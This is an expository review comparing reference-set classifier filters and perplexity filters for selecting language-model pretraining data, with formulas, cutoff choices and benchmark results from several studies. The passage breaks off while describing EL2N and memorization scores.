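# Reference-set and perplexity filters for language-model pretraining data: bias and downstream performance

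## What a pretraining data filter does, and two ways to score a document

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its parameters over billions or trillions of tokens so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually follow. They teach it to follow instructions afterwards. Much of the pretraining text comes from the public web, and developers discard most of what they collect before training starts. A pretraining data filter is a procedure for deciding which text to keep.

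The decision about which documents to keep affects how well the finished model performs and whose writing it learns from. Once the obvious rubbish has been removed, much of the remaining selection uses two families of filter. One scores each document by how closely it resembles a set of texts that someone chose as good examples, and the other by how easily a language model predicts it.

### What cleaning leaves behind

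Pretraining text usually comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds about 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, and gains three to five billion pages each month. The pretraining pool is the collection of text from which a filter selects. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) released what was then the largest public pool, with 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents that Common Crawl gathered before 2023.

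Developers start on such a pool with crude steps that take little compute. They run a language identifier and drop pages in languages they don't want. Then they apply hand-written rules, most of which use simple measures such as the number of words, the number of repeated lines or the ratio of symbols to words. One widely copied rule drops pages with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with". Another drops a page if a single repeated line makes up more than 30 percent of it. Developers also remove duplicates. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) found in *CCNet* that duplicated paragraphs made up 70 percent of the text in a Common Crawl snapshot, and that much of this duplicated text was menus, cookie warnings and contact details.

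These steps remove most of the tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran them on a 670-million-token sample of the 240-trillion-token pool. The English filter alone left 28.2 percent of the tokens. The full set of rules, which imitates the 2023 dataset RefinedWeb, left 13 percent. Deduplication and a trained classifier then reduced that to 2.1 percent of the original sample.

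Rules leave plenty of poor text for the classifier to remove. A rule that counts surface features doesn't measure what a page is about, and a page of invented product reviews can have ordinary sentences, few repeated lines and many uses of "the". Wenzek and colleagues found that documents stuffed with keyword lists remained after deduplication and language identification. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a recent pipeline for processing Common Crawl, separates noise, which rules can remove, from "semantically weak content", which typically takes a trained model to remove. Rules can also remove good text. Albalak and colleagues point out that a rule against lines of very uniform length makes sense for source code but would throw out a lot of poetry.

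Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, argue that rules can remove some noisy examples but do not measure how good an individual document is, and that the field has no established way to do so. One reason is that nobody has defined a good document. Albalak and colleagues report that "high-quality" commonly means written by people and probably edited, which covers Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles but leaves out most of what people write. Some developers go no further than rules; RefinedWeb and Dolma, another large open dataset, were built without a quality filter. Developers who do filter for quality need a numerical proxy for it.

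### Score, rank, keep, train, test

Reference-set and perplexity filters both use a scoring function to give every document a value. The developer ranks the pool by that value and keeps part of the ranking. Albalak and colleagues describe data selection in general this way, as a utility function plus a selection mechanism. The share of the pool that the developer keeps is called the keep fraction.

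The scores don't determine the keep fraction, so developers have to choose it. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an 800-gigabyte training collection, reports that raising one filter parameter from 1 to 9 reduces the keep fraction from 59 percent to 6 percent. The team chose 3, which kept about 24 percent, because that gave them the amount of web text they needed. Li and colleagues tried keeping 20, 15 and 10 percent and got the best results with 10. That 10 percent is a share of the documents that had already passed the rules, not of the whole crawl, so keep fractions from different papers are comparable only if the pools had been cleaned in similar ways beforehand. Some filters also add randomness to the cutoff, which gives low-scoring documents a small chance of being kept.

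Scoring has to be cheap because the filter scores every document. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, scored 211 million documents in 37 minutes on one 128-core machine for $1.42. They used KenLM, a standard tool for building models from counts of short word sequences. Running a large neural network over hundreds of billions of pages would take far more computation.

A document's score cannot show whether the filter worked, so researchers train a model on the documents the filter kept and test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The comparison between filters is fair only if nothing but the data changes. Li and colleagues therefore built a testbed in which everyone filters the same pool, trains with the same code and settings, and tests on the same 53 tasks. Because training is expensive, researchers make most comparisons on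 small models and rely on the ranking of filters carrying over to larger ones. When Li and colleagues checked this on ten datasets, the benchmark scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.956 with those of models with 6.9 billion.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text was for a particular language model to predict. Take a document x of n tokens. The model gives each token a probability, conditional on the tokens before it. Take the negative logarithm of each probability, average over the document, and undo the logarithm:

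$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. In base 2 the negative logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. They average 2.5 bits, so the perplexity is $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text was easy for the model to predict.

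Marion and colleagues write perplexity with the exponential function, as above, while Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, write it as a power of 2. The two give the same result if each uses the matching logarithm base. Averaging over tokens keeps long documents from scoring worse merely for being long, but a single surprising token can still raise the perplexity of a short text a lot. Changing the last probability in the example from 1/16 to 1/1024 raises the perplexity from 5.7 to 16.

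A document's perplexity depends on the language model used to compute it. The model used to rank documents is called the scoring model, and it can differ from the model the developer plans to train. Ankner and colleagues used a scoring model with 125 million parameters to choose data for a model with 3 billion. Marion and colleagues also did the reverse, using a scoring model with 52 billion parameters to choose data for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion.

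### Two families of filter

A reference-set filter uses a small collection of documents chosen as examples of good text. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish this reference set from the pool, then ranks pool documents by the classifier's score. The score tracks the density ratio, which is roughly how much more likely a document is in the reference set than in the pool. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, began the modern line of this method, known in the literature as classifier-based quality filtering. OpenAI had found that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than curated collections, so it trained a logistic-regression classifier with curated collections as the good examples and raw Common Crawl as the contrast. The crawl went from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes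 after filtering. Reference sets have changed considerably since then. For their final filter, Li and colleagues used about 200,000 documents of instruction-style text and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, rather than books or Wikipedia.

A perplexity filter keeps documents from the low, middle or high part of the perplexity range under a scoring model. In November 2019, Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook AI published a pipeline that scores Common Crawl text with 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it. They trained one model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They then used the perplexity scores to split each language's documents into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. They kept all three, reasoning that even poorly scoring text might suit some application. Later users of the pipeline discarded documents based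 on these scores.

Both families of filter are still in use. *AutoData* (September 2026), a paper on automating the search for selection methods, includes one filter from each among its baselines.

### Where the line between them blurs

Reference-set filters rely on someone's taste, and some perplexity filters do too, although they appear to rely on prediction alone. Whether a perplexity filter does depends on the text used to train its scoring model. Marion and colleagues present perplexity as a method that needs no preselected high-quality dataset, but that is false of some perplexity filters, including one they ran themselves.

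Many of the models used to score documents were trained on a curated set. The CCNet models were trained on Wikipedia, and Kim and colleagues report that Wikipedia remains the common choice for filters built on KenLM. For their own perplexity baseline, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. Low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia roughly means that a document reads like Wikipedia, so the filter depends on a reference set as much as a classifier does. If the choice of Wikipedia biases the selection toward certain kinds of writer, scoring by perplexity does not remove that bias.

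A perplexity filter still differs from a classifier in that its scoring model is trained only on good examples, whereas the classifier's training data also includes examples from the pool. This caused a problem for Kim and colleagues, whose model, trained on scientific papers and textbooks, let through advertising for online roulette because advertisers tend to write politely. To address this, they trained a second model on spam and social-media posts and subtracted its score, which makes a perplexity filter somewhat more like a classifier.

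Other scoring models were trained on a random sample of the pool itself. Ankner and colleagues randomly split their dataset in two, trained the 125-million-parameter model on one part and used it to score the other. Nobody picked out good documents, so this filter has no reference set. Low perplexity now means that a document is typical of the pool, and there is no particular reason to think that the most typical web text is the best. Ankner and colleagues got their best results from the middle half of the perplexity range on Dolma, which is mostly web text, and from the highest half on the Pile, most of which comes from curated sources.

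The last option is a model that someone else trained on a large general corpus. The biggest scoring models in the experiments by Marion and colleagues, from 6 to 52 billion parameters, were the AI company Cohere's own language models, and the perplexity baseline in *AutoData* uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general model from Alibaba. Although nobody assembled these corpora as a reference set for the filter, the models' developers chose them and probably filtered them, so the scores may reflect earlier judgments about good text that nobody can identify.

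Whether a filter uses perplexity and whether it depends on a reference set are separate questions, but the usual terms don't distinguish them. Li and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, call both families "model-based" quality filtering, while *FLUX* uses the phrase for classifiers. Albalak and colleagues define perplexity-based quality filtering as training a language model on a reference corpus, which covers the Wikipedia-trained filters but not the one Ankner and colleagues built. Both Ankner and colleagues and Marion and colleagues call the scoring model a "reference model", even when the procedure uses no reference set. A claim that "model-based filtering" helps, or that "perplexity filtering" does not, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the scoring model was trained on.

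### Two ways to judge the result

Researchers also use perplexity to evaluate the trained model. They compute the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to text kept out of training. This is the held-out loss, and its exponential is the model's perplexity on that text. They can also measure downstream performance, which is the model's accuracy on benchmark tasks. Held-out loss and downstream performance usually improve together as a model grows, but they may not when the training data changes.

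Ankner and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one on the unfiltered Pile and one on the half of it with the highest perplexity. The second model did worse on held-out text from the Pile, with a perplexity of 8.51 against 7.83, but better on question-answering tasks, with an average of 15.62 against 13.73. The same reversal appeared on Dolma. Filtering changes the mix of text, so a model trained on filtered text is worse at predicting held-out text from the unfiltered mix. Whether that matters depends on what the model is for, and most developers want it to answer questions.

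The main benchmark score in the comparisons below is CORE, which Li and colleagues built from 22 of their 53 tasks, choosing those that give a steady signal even for small models. They rescale accuracy on each task so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, then average the results. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gets 25 percent right, an accuracy of 62.5 percent is halfway from guessing to perfect and scores 50. Without the rescaling, a test with two options would look easier than one with four simply because random guesses are right more often. Ankner and colleagues rescale in the same way but use 33 tasks of their own, so their score of 15.62 is not directly comparable to a CORE score.

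The choice of measure matters in judging the newest challenge to filtering itself. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters on their 670-million-token sample and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but once the models were large enough and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered ones. Their main measure was held-out loss, averaged over three text collections, because it gives smoother readings than benchmarks with few questions. The finding is therefore less directly applicable to downstream performance, although the three collections were not samples of the raw pool, so the objection from Ankner and colleagues does not apply in its simple form. For the full 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered data would overtake data filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at around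 $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Below that scale, where compute is the limiting factor, they still expect filtering to be important.

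## The case for scoring documents against a curated reference set

Advocates of reference-set filters think that developers do not need an agreed definition of a good document. Almost anyone can tell that an encyclopedia article is better than a page of keyword spam, but few people could write a rule that sorts every case correctly. With a reference set, the developer only has to choose examples, and a small classifier trained on them scores the rest of the pool. The classifier needs little enough compute to run over trillions of tokens, far more than people could read.

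OpenAI reasoned this way when it built GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, "a proxy for high-quality documents".

Li and colleagues used a reference-set filter to build a dataset called DCLM-Baseline, added code and mathematics, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the result. It scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 percent after training with 6.6 times as much compute. The filter also seemed to make hand-picked sources unnecessary. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers improved models trained on weaker web datasets, but lowered the CORE score of the model trained on DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

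### Building the classifier

The developer starts by collecting positive examples, texts that represent good writing. These need careful preparation because a classifier will use any difference between the positive and negative examples, including accidental ones. Li and colleagues deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from Wikipedia articles because at least one of them appears in 90 percent of articles, and the classifier could have learned to look for them. They also cut books into passages of at most 2,048 tokens. Half of their best reference set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants, and the other half came from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5). For ELI5, they joined each question to its top-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the answer scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments.

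Negative examples are usually a random sample of the pool, and nobody checks their quality, so some of them are good text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the classifier that Li and colleagues used and found that it gave scores near zero to many well-formed, informative pages, often ones that read like news articles. Li and colleagues took their negatives from an earlier version of their cleaned web data, made with an extraction tool that strips out more menus and repeated notices. They suspect that this helped, because a classifier might otherwise rely on those menus and notices instead of the main text.

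Some developers add harder negatives. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), a coding model, these included code that resembled the good examples but lacked comments, and files that a first classifier had accepted but a separate quality check had marked down. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) used web pages that scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles under an earlier classifier. These tend to be fluent pages with little educational content, such as school notices about enrolment and newspaper collections. In French, a model trained on the resulting selection averaged 41.7 percent on eight benchmarks, against 40.9 percent with random negatives.

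The classifier takes each document as a list of numbers, called features. For GPT-3, OpenAI used hashed word counts. A hash function assigns every word to one of a fixed number of slots, and the features are the number of words in each slot, so word order is lost. Li and colleagues used fastText, which learns a short vector for every word, averages the vectors over the document, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. FastText can also learn vectors for pairs of adjacent words, which raised CORE from 40.0 to 41.0 in their test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Turki and colleagues used embeddings, in which a pretrained neural network turns the whole document into 768 numbers and a very small network classifies those.

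Richer features take more compute and do not always help. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues got a CORE score of 30.2 using fastText to filter the data, 27.2 using a linear classifier on embeddings, and 27.5 using no quality classifier.

Training adjusts a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that positive examples score near 1 and negative examples near 0. In the simplest case, logistic regression, the score of a document $x$ with features $\phi(x)$ is

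$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)\right)}$$

The developer computes this score for every document in the pool and then needs a cutoff. Li and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of the ranking. OpenAI used a random rule that still let in some text unlike the reference set. For each document the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded $1-s$. With the software function OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a document works out as

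$$P(\text{keep}\mid s)=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI set α to 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText. A document with a score of 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept falls to 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and 0.2 percent at 0. *The Pile* sets the same α to 3, which keeps many more low-scoring documents. At that setting, a document scoring 0.5 has a 30 percent chance of being kept, and one scoring 0 has a one in eight chance.

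Much of the appeal is that this scoring takes little compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Ultra-FineWeb* that a fastText classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. A classifier built on a neural language model would need about 6,000 hours on a high-end GPU.

### Ratings in place of a reference set

The best-known variant uses a large model's ratings instead of a collection of good documents. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the cleaned web dataset FineWeb. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to predict the rating from an embedding of the page, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which total about 1.3 trillion tokens.

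*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the rating instructions, changed only to name the language. Points are cumulative. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertising, and another for touching on matters relevant to education, even if only superficially or in a disorganised way. To earn the third point, the page must suit educational use and introduce key concepts from school curricula. The fifth is for outstanding pages that are perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school.

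This variant gives up part of the original argument, because FineWeb-Edu's developers described a good document in writing and the large model applied their description. It keeps the second half of the reference-set method, in which a fast classifier imitates a judgment that takes more compute. The imitation can go through several stages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes this process for a Turkish language model. A large model scored about 6,000 documents on a scale like FineWeb-Edu's. A fastText classifier trained on those scores predicted the right one only 54 percent of the time. A larger neural classifier was right 70.7 percent of the time and within one point 93.9 percent of the time, but processed only 96.5 documents per second. A new fastText model was then trained on about 480,000 of the larger classifier's keep-or-discard decisions. It agreed with the larger classifier on 94.4 percent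 of documents in a fresh batch and processed 8,880 documents per second. Scoring 200 billion documents, the size of the pool that Li and colleagues released, would take about 66 years on one machine at the slower speed and about 260 days at the faster one.

A classifier trained to copy a model's ratings can be no better than those ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that people who rated pages by the FineWeb-Edu instructions gave scores averaging 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. That is a big difference on a five-point scale with a cutoff of 3, but it probably overstates the usual gap, because the study used the pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia.

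### Which examples work

The method relies on human judgment to choose the reference set, and Li and colleagues tested how much that choice matters. They built classifiers from several sets of positive examples, holding the negatives and the number of examples fixed. They used each classifier to filter the same rule-cleaned text, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on what was left. They also varied the share of text kept under the best classifier. In a separate experiment with the same training settings, they trained a model without any quality classifier.

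| Positive examples | Share of documents kept | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no classifier) | all | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

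Classifiers trained on Wikipedia, on OpenWebText2 (a public imitation of WebText), and on the mixture that imitates GPT-3's reference set all led to lower CORE scores than using no classifier. Most people would have named these sources as good writing, and developers did so for years. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25 percent, most of the models were too weak for the comparison to mean much, although the Wikipedia classifier came second.

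This weakens the simple form of the argument. People may find it easy to recognise good text, but the text they choose does not necessarily improve a language model. Li and colleagues concluded from their own data that human judgments of quality have "only limited value" for finding good training data. The winning examples are questions and instructions followed by answers. Most benchmark tasks also take this form, so some of the gain may come from the format.

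A weaker case for reference-set filters still holds. A small classifier can use a set of chosen examples to select similar documents from a huge pool, and some choices of examples produce a better model than no filter does. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes this classifier as giving strong results at web scale.

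The Marin project, an open effort to build language models, reached a different ranking in its *Quality Classifier Comparison*. It trained classifiers on different positive examples, used them to keep the top 20 percent of a sample of FineWeb, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the filtered data. The negatives were similar to those Li and colleagues used. Using question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange as positives gave the best result in bits per byte, with Wikipedia close behind. Scientific papers and Wikipedia did especially well on the project's internal evaluation. Adding more ELI5 helped more than adding more OpenHermes.

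Bits per byte is a form of held-out loss, and Wikipedia could easily be a good reference set for lowering it but a poor one for raising benchmark accuracy. The models were also smaller and the cutoff looser. The Marin comparison is a short set of notes with no error estimates. It doesn't overturn the result from Li and colleagues, but it shows that the best reference set depends on what the developer measures.

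A broader reference set is not always better. *The Pile* describes a classifier trained with the whole collection as positives, including its books, code, legal opinions and email. That classifier had low sensitivity, so the final version used only OpenWebText2 as positives. In tests by Li and colleagues, though, the GPT-3-like mixture beat both Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 on their own.

### Testing the examples before training the classifier

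If taste is a poor guide, developers could measure which examples help. The obvious way is to train a classifier on each candidate reference set, filter the pool with it, and train a language model on the result, but this takes a lot of time and compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the technical report on a set of small models for phones and laptops, describes a method that needs less compute, and Wang and colleagues give a fuller account of it.

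One approach assumes that text which directly improves a language model will also make good positive examples for a classifier. The researchers first trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. To test a candidate set, they continued training for 10 billion tokens, 30 percent from the candidate set and 70 percent from the usual mixture, and compared the benchmark scores with those of a model continued on the usual mixture alone. Each test took about 110 GPU hours, against 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

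The candidates that passed included web pages that a large model had rated above 4, OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, real textbooks, textbook-like text written by language models, and pages from a targeted crawl. The negatives came from many public web datasets, not just the pool. Wang and colleagues then trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 examples, half of them positive, and kept documents that scored above 0.5.

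They compared filters by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Average scores on nine English benchmarks were 42.3 percent for the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb, 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for their own selection. When they applied the classifiers to the pool from Li and colleagues, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller, with averages of 45.6, 46.6 and 47.3 percent.

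These results support choosing examples by measurement, but the method only tests whether text helps a nearly finished model during its last stretch of training, when that text makes up less than a third of the mixture. A filter has to find text that works as most of the training data from the beginning. Wang and colleagues checked the shortcut against full training runs on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and found similar trends, which is reassuring but covers only one pair of datasets. The procedure also replaces human taste with benchmark scores, so the reference set will miss whatever the benchmarks miss.

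Retraining the classifier on its own selections did little after the first repeat. The average went from 44.8 percent in the first round to 45.9 in the second and 45.7 in the third. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice of starting examples matters more than repeated refinement.

### Why a strict cutoff hurt one filter and helped another

If a classifier's score tracked quality perfectly, a developer with plenty of text could only gain by filtering more strictly. Gao (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, using a classifier with OpenWebText2 as its positives and raw Common Crawl as its negatives. Gao varied α in GPT-3's random cutoff to discard between 41 and 93 percent of documents. Each training set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering drew on more of the crawl without reducing the amount of training text. Each model had 1.3 billion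 parameters.

Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose with moderate filtering and then fell, and the most heavily filtered model was the best on almost none of them. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise hard for it. A moderate cutoff removes obvious junk, but a severe one selects whatever looks most like OpenWebText2, including pages that resemble it only superficially, and discards good text of other kinds.

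Gao tested this explanation by measuring how much text in each training set resembled books. A filter that favoured quality in general should raise the share of book-like text as it gets stricter, because junk does not resemble books. The share stayed roughly flat until the filter discarded about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts followed the same pattern but dropped sooner.

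Li and colleagues found that stricter filtering worked better, at least down to keeping 10 percent of the cleaned data. A shortage of text can't explain Gao's worst results, because the training sets were all the same size. That also rules out the effect that Mohri and colleagues describe, in which filtered data does worse than the full pool because a large model trains on the smaller set repeatedly. Gao's filter was not the stricter of the two, since Li and colleagues kept 10 percent of what remained after cleaning, and their finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool.

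The difference in reference sets explains more. When Li and colleagues used OpenWebText2, the same positives as Gao, their 10 percent cutoff gave the worst CORE score in the table, 3.6 points below using no classifier. This agrees with Gao's result, though their model was five times as large. A strict cutoff selects strongly for whatever the classifier scores highly, which helps only if those documents are better training data. The explanation isn't proven, because nobody tested OpenHermes and ELI5 as positives in Gao's setup, and Li and colleagues didn't vary the cutoff for OpenWebText2. Their pool was also cleaner, so a moderate cutoff had less junk to remove.

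The better reference set may run into the same problem at a stricter cutoff, since the 10 and 15 percent cutoffs already scored about the same on average across all 53 tasks, at 21.4 and 21.5. Li and colleagues report no cutoff below 10 percent in this test, and they could hardly have gone much lower. The pool they assign to models of this size holds 7.85 trillion tokens, so the 1.6 percent rate would yield about 124 billion, slightly less than the 138 billion on which the model trained.

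Wang and colleagues found something closer to Gao's pattern when they applied a stricter filter, keeping only documents that several of their classifiers had accepted. The English average rose from 45.9 to 46.3 percent, and accuracy on the harder set of ARC, a test of school science questions, reached 38.3 percent, against 25.2 for unfiltered FineWeb. But the model did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text on three tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande. On PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 71.2 percent. Because the average gives equal weight to nine tests, it can rise despite losses like these.

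The best cutoff also varies by language. Using a classifier trained on many languages, Turki and colleagues found that keeping 15 percent of the text rather than 10 raised the average score from 40.6 to 42.1 percent in French and from 38.6 to 39.0 in Spanish. In Arabic, where they had much less text, keeping 10 or 20 percent did worse than keeping 56 percent, because the model had to repeat the smaller selections five or ten times.

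### How much depends on the draw

A reference-set classifier learns from a random sample of positives and negatives, and another sample would give a slightly different classifier. Turki and colleagues measured the effect in French with one-billion-parameter models. The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.5 percent, and the one trained on text filtered with their baseline classifier averaged 40.9. They then drew new training examples for the classifier from the same sources, filtered again, and trained a new model. It averaged 40.1, so the gain from filtering fell by more than half. When they kept the filtered data and changed only the random seed for training the language model, the average was 40.6.

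They concluded that the classifier's training sample is the larger source of instability, but one run of each kind in one language is thin evidence for ranking two sources of noise. There is better evidence that a new sample can move the result by most of a point. In Spanish, the new sample raised the average from 37.5 to 38.4. The shift was 0.3 points in Arabic, where the baseline filter hadn't improved on unfiltered text, and 0.1 in Chinese. Using every available positive example instead of a sample didn't solve the problem in French, where it gave 40.5.

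Noise of this size makes some of the earlier comparisons less certain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. The gaps between their reference sets, from 3.5 to 6.3 CORE points, are too large for sampling noise of this kind to explain. Their gaps between cutoffs are only 1.2 and 1.1 points. A shift of 0.8 points of plain accuracy on a four-option test is about one point on the CORE scale, so either gap could be partly due to chance, although the steady decline in scores as the cutoff rises from 10 to 15 to 20 percent makes that less likely. A second draw of examples might reverse the 0.2-point drop that Wang and colleagues saw in their third round of retraining, or their 0.4-point gain from combining classifiers.

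## The case for scoring documents by a language model's perplexity

A filter that used Wikipedia as its reference set selected worse training data than no classifier at all, even though most people would call Wikipedia good writing. Developers who use perplexity filters hope to avoid choosing a reference set. They argue that a language model's own predictions show which text is worth training on. A page with very high perplexity is probably noise, such as scrambled characters or a string of unrelated keywords. The model would learn little from a page with very low perplexity, because it already gives high probability to each next token. On this argument, the useful text lies in between, and developers can find it without defining good writing.

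*SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, applies this reasoning to fine-tuning data. Its developers discarded the 5 percent of samples with the lowest perplexity because the model had already learned them, and the 5 percent with the highest because those tended to contain more errors. They built a separate dataset for each base model, since a sample's perplexity depends on the model. For pretraining, Marion and colleagues argued in 2023 that scores free of "human judgments of data quality" were a promising way to select text automatically.

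### The procedure

Ankner and colleagues set out the full method, which has five steps:

1. Split the pool at random into a small part and a large part, and train a scoring model on the small part. A developer who already has a suitable model can skip this step.
2. Compute the perplexity of every sequence in the large part.
3. Convert each perplexity to a rank $F(x)$ between 0 and 1, the share of sequences with a lower perplexity than $x$.
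4. Choose a keep fraction $r$ and a range. The low range keeps sequences with $F(x)<r$. The middle range keeps those with $\tfrac12-\tfrac r2<F(x)<\tfrac12+\tfrac r2$. The high range keeps those with $F(x)>1-r$.
5. Train the final model on what remains.

With a keep fraction of 30 percent, the middle range runs from the 35th to the 65th percentile. The split in step 1 matters because a model tends to give low perplexity to text it has already trained on.

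Marion and colleagues joined all their documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length that the final model reads at once. One score could therefore cover the end of one document and the beginning of another.

These steps don't determine which range of perplexity to keep. One end of a classifier's score means "good" because somebody labelled the training examples, whereas perplexity only measures how hard a document is for the model to predict.

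### Keeping the easiest text

In 2019, Wenzek and colleagues wanted web pages that read like Wikipedia, so they treated low perplexity under language models trained on Wikipedia as good. They set separate cutoffs for each language because perplexities were bunched together in some languages and spread out in others. They attributed the difference to the size of each Wikipedia. The English model had over 40 times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

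To check the ranking, they trained word vectors, which represent each word's meaning as a list of numbers, on each third of the English text. Vectors trained on the lowest-perplexity third scored 77.9 on a standard set of analogy questions, compared with 74.2 for the middle third and 62.0 for the highest. The Polish scores followed the same order with smaller gaps (65.3, 62.8 and 59.9). Word vectors are far simpler than language models, so this was only early support for the ranking.

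Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on language models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They took 178 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned web dataset, and kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. They then trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model on these 44 billion tokens for almost two passes. It averaged 25.3 on 19 tasks, after rescaling for random guessing, against 22.2 for models trained on unfiltered C4. With 2.8 billion parameters, the filter made almost no difference.

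The larger model's gain is also uncertain. Its unfiltered score is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 1.4, which implies that single runs typically land about 3 points from the average. The gain is about the same size, and the filtered score seems to come from one run. The evidence is stronger for OSCAR, a noisier web dataset, where the same filter raised the larger model's average from 21.4 to 23.3, with a standard error of 0.5.

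Some developers still treat high perplexity as a sign of poor text. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of Chinese legal models, reports a clear correlation between poor text and high perplexity under a general 4-billion-parameter model. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using the Wikipedia-trained models from 2019 to find scanned documents that text-recognition software had garbled.

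### Testing all three ranges

Marion and colleagues tested whether low perplexity was best. They started with a random sample of 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot. They had already used rules to remove repetitive pages, pages full of special characters, and explicit or toxic text. They kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the sample, from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. Their main measure was the models' perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot.

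They compared perplexity with two scores that take more compute. The first, EL2N, measures how far a partly trained model's predictions are from the actual next token:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{y}_j-y_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible token at position $j$, and $y_j$ is a list with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. The other score measures memorization. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence, had it generate 32 more, and measured the share that matched the original tokens.

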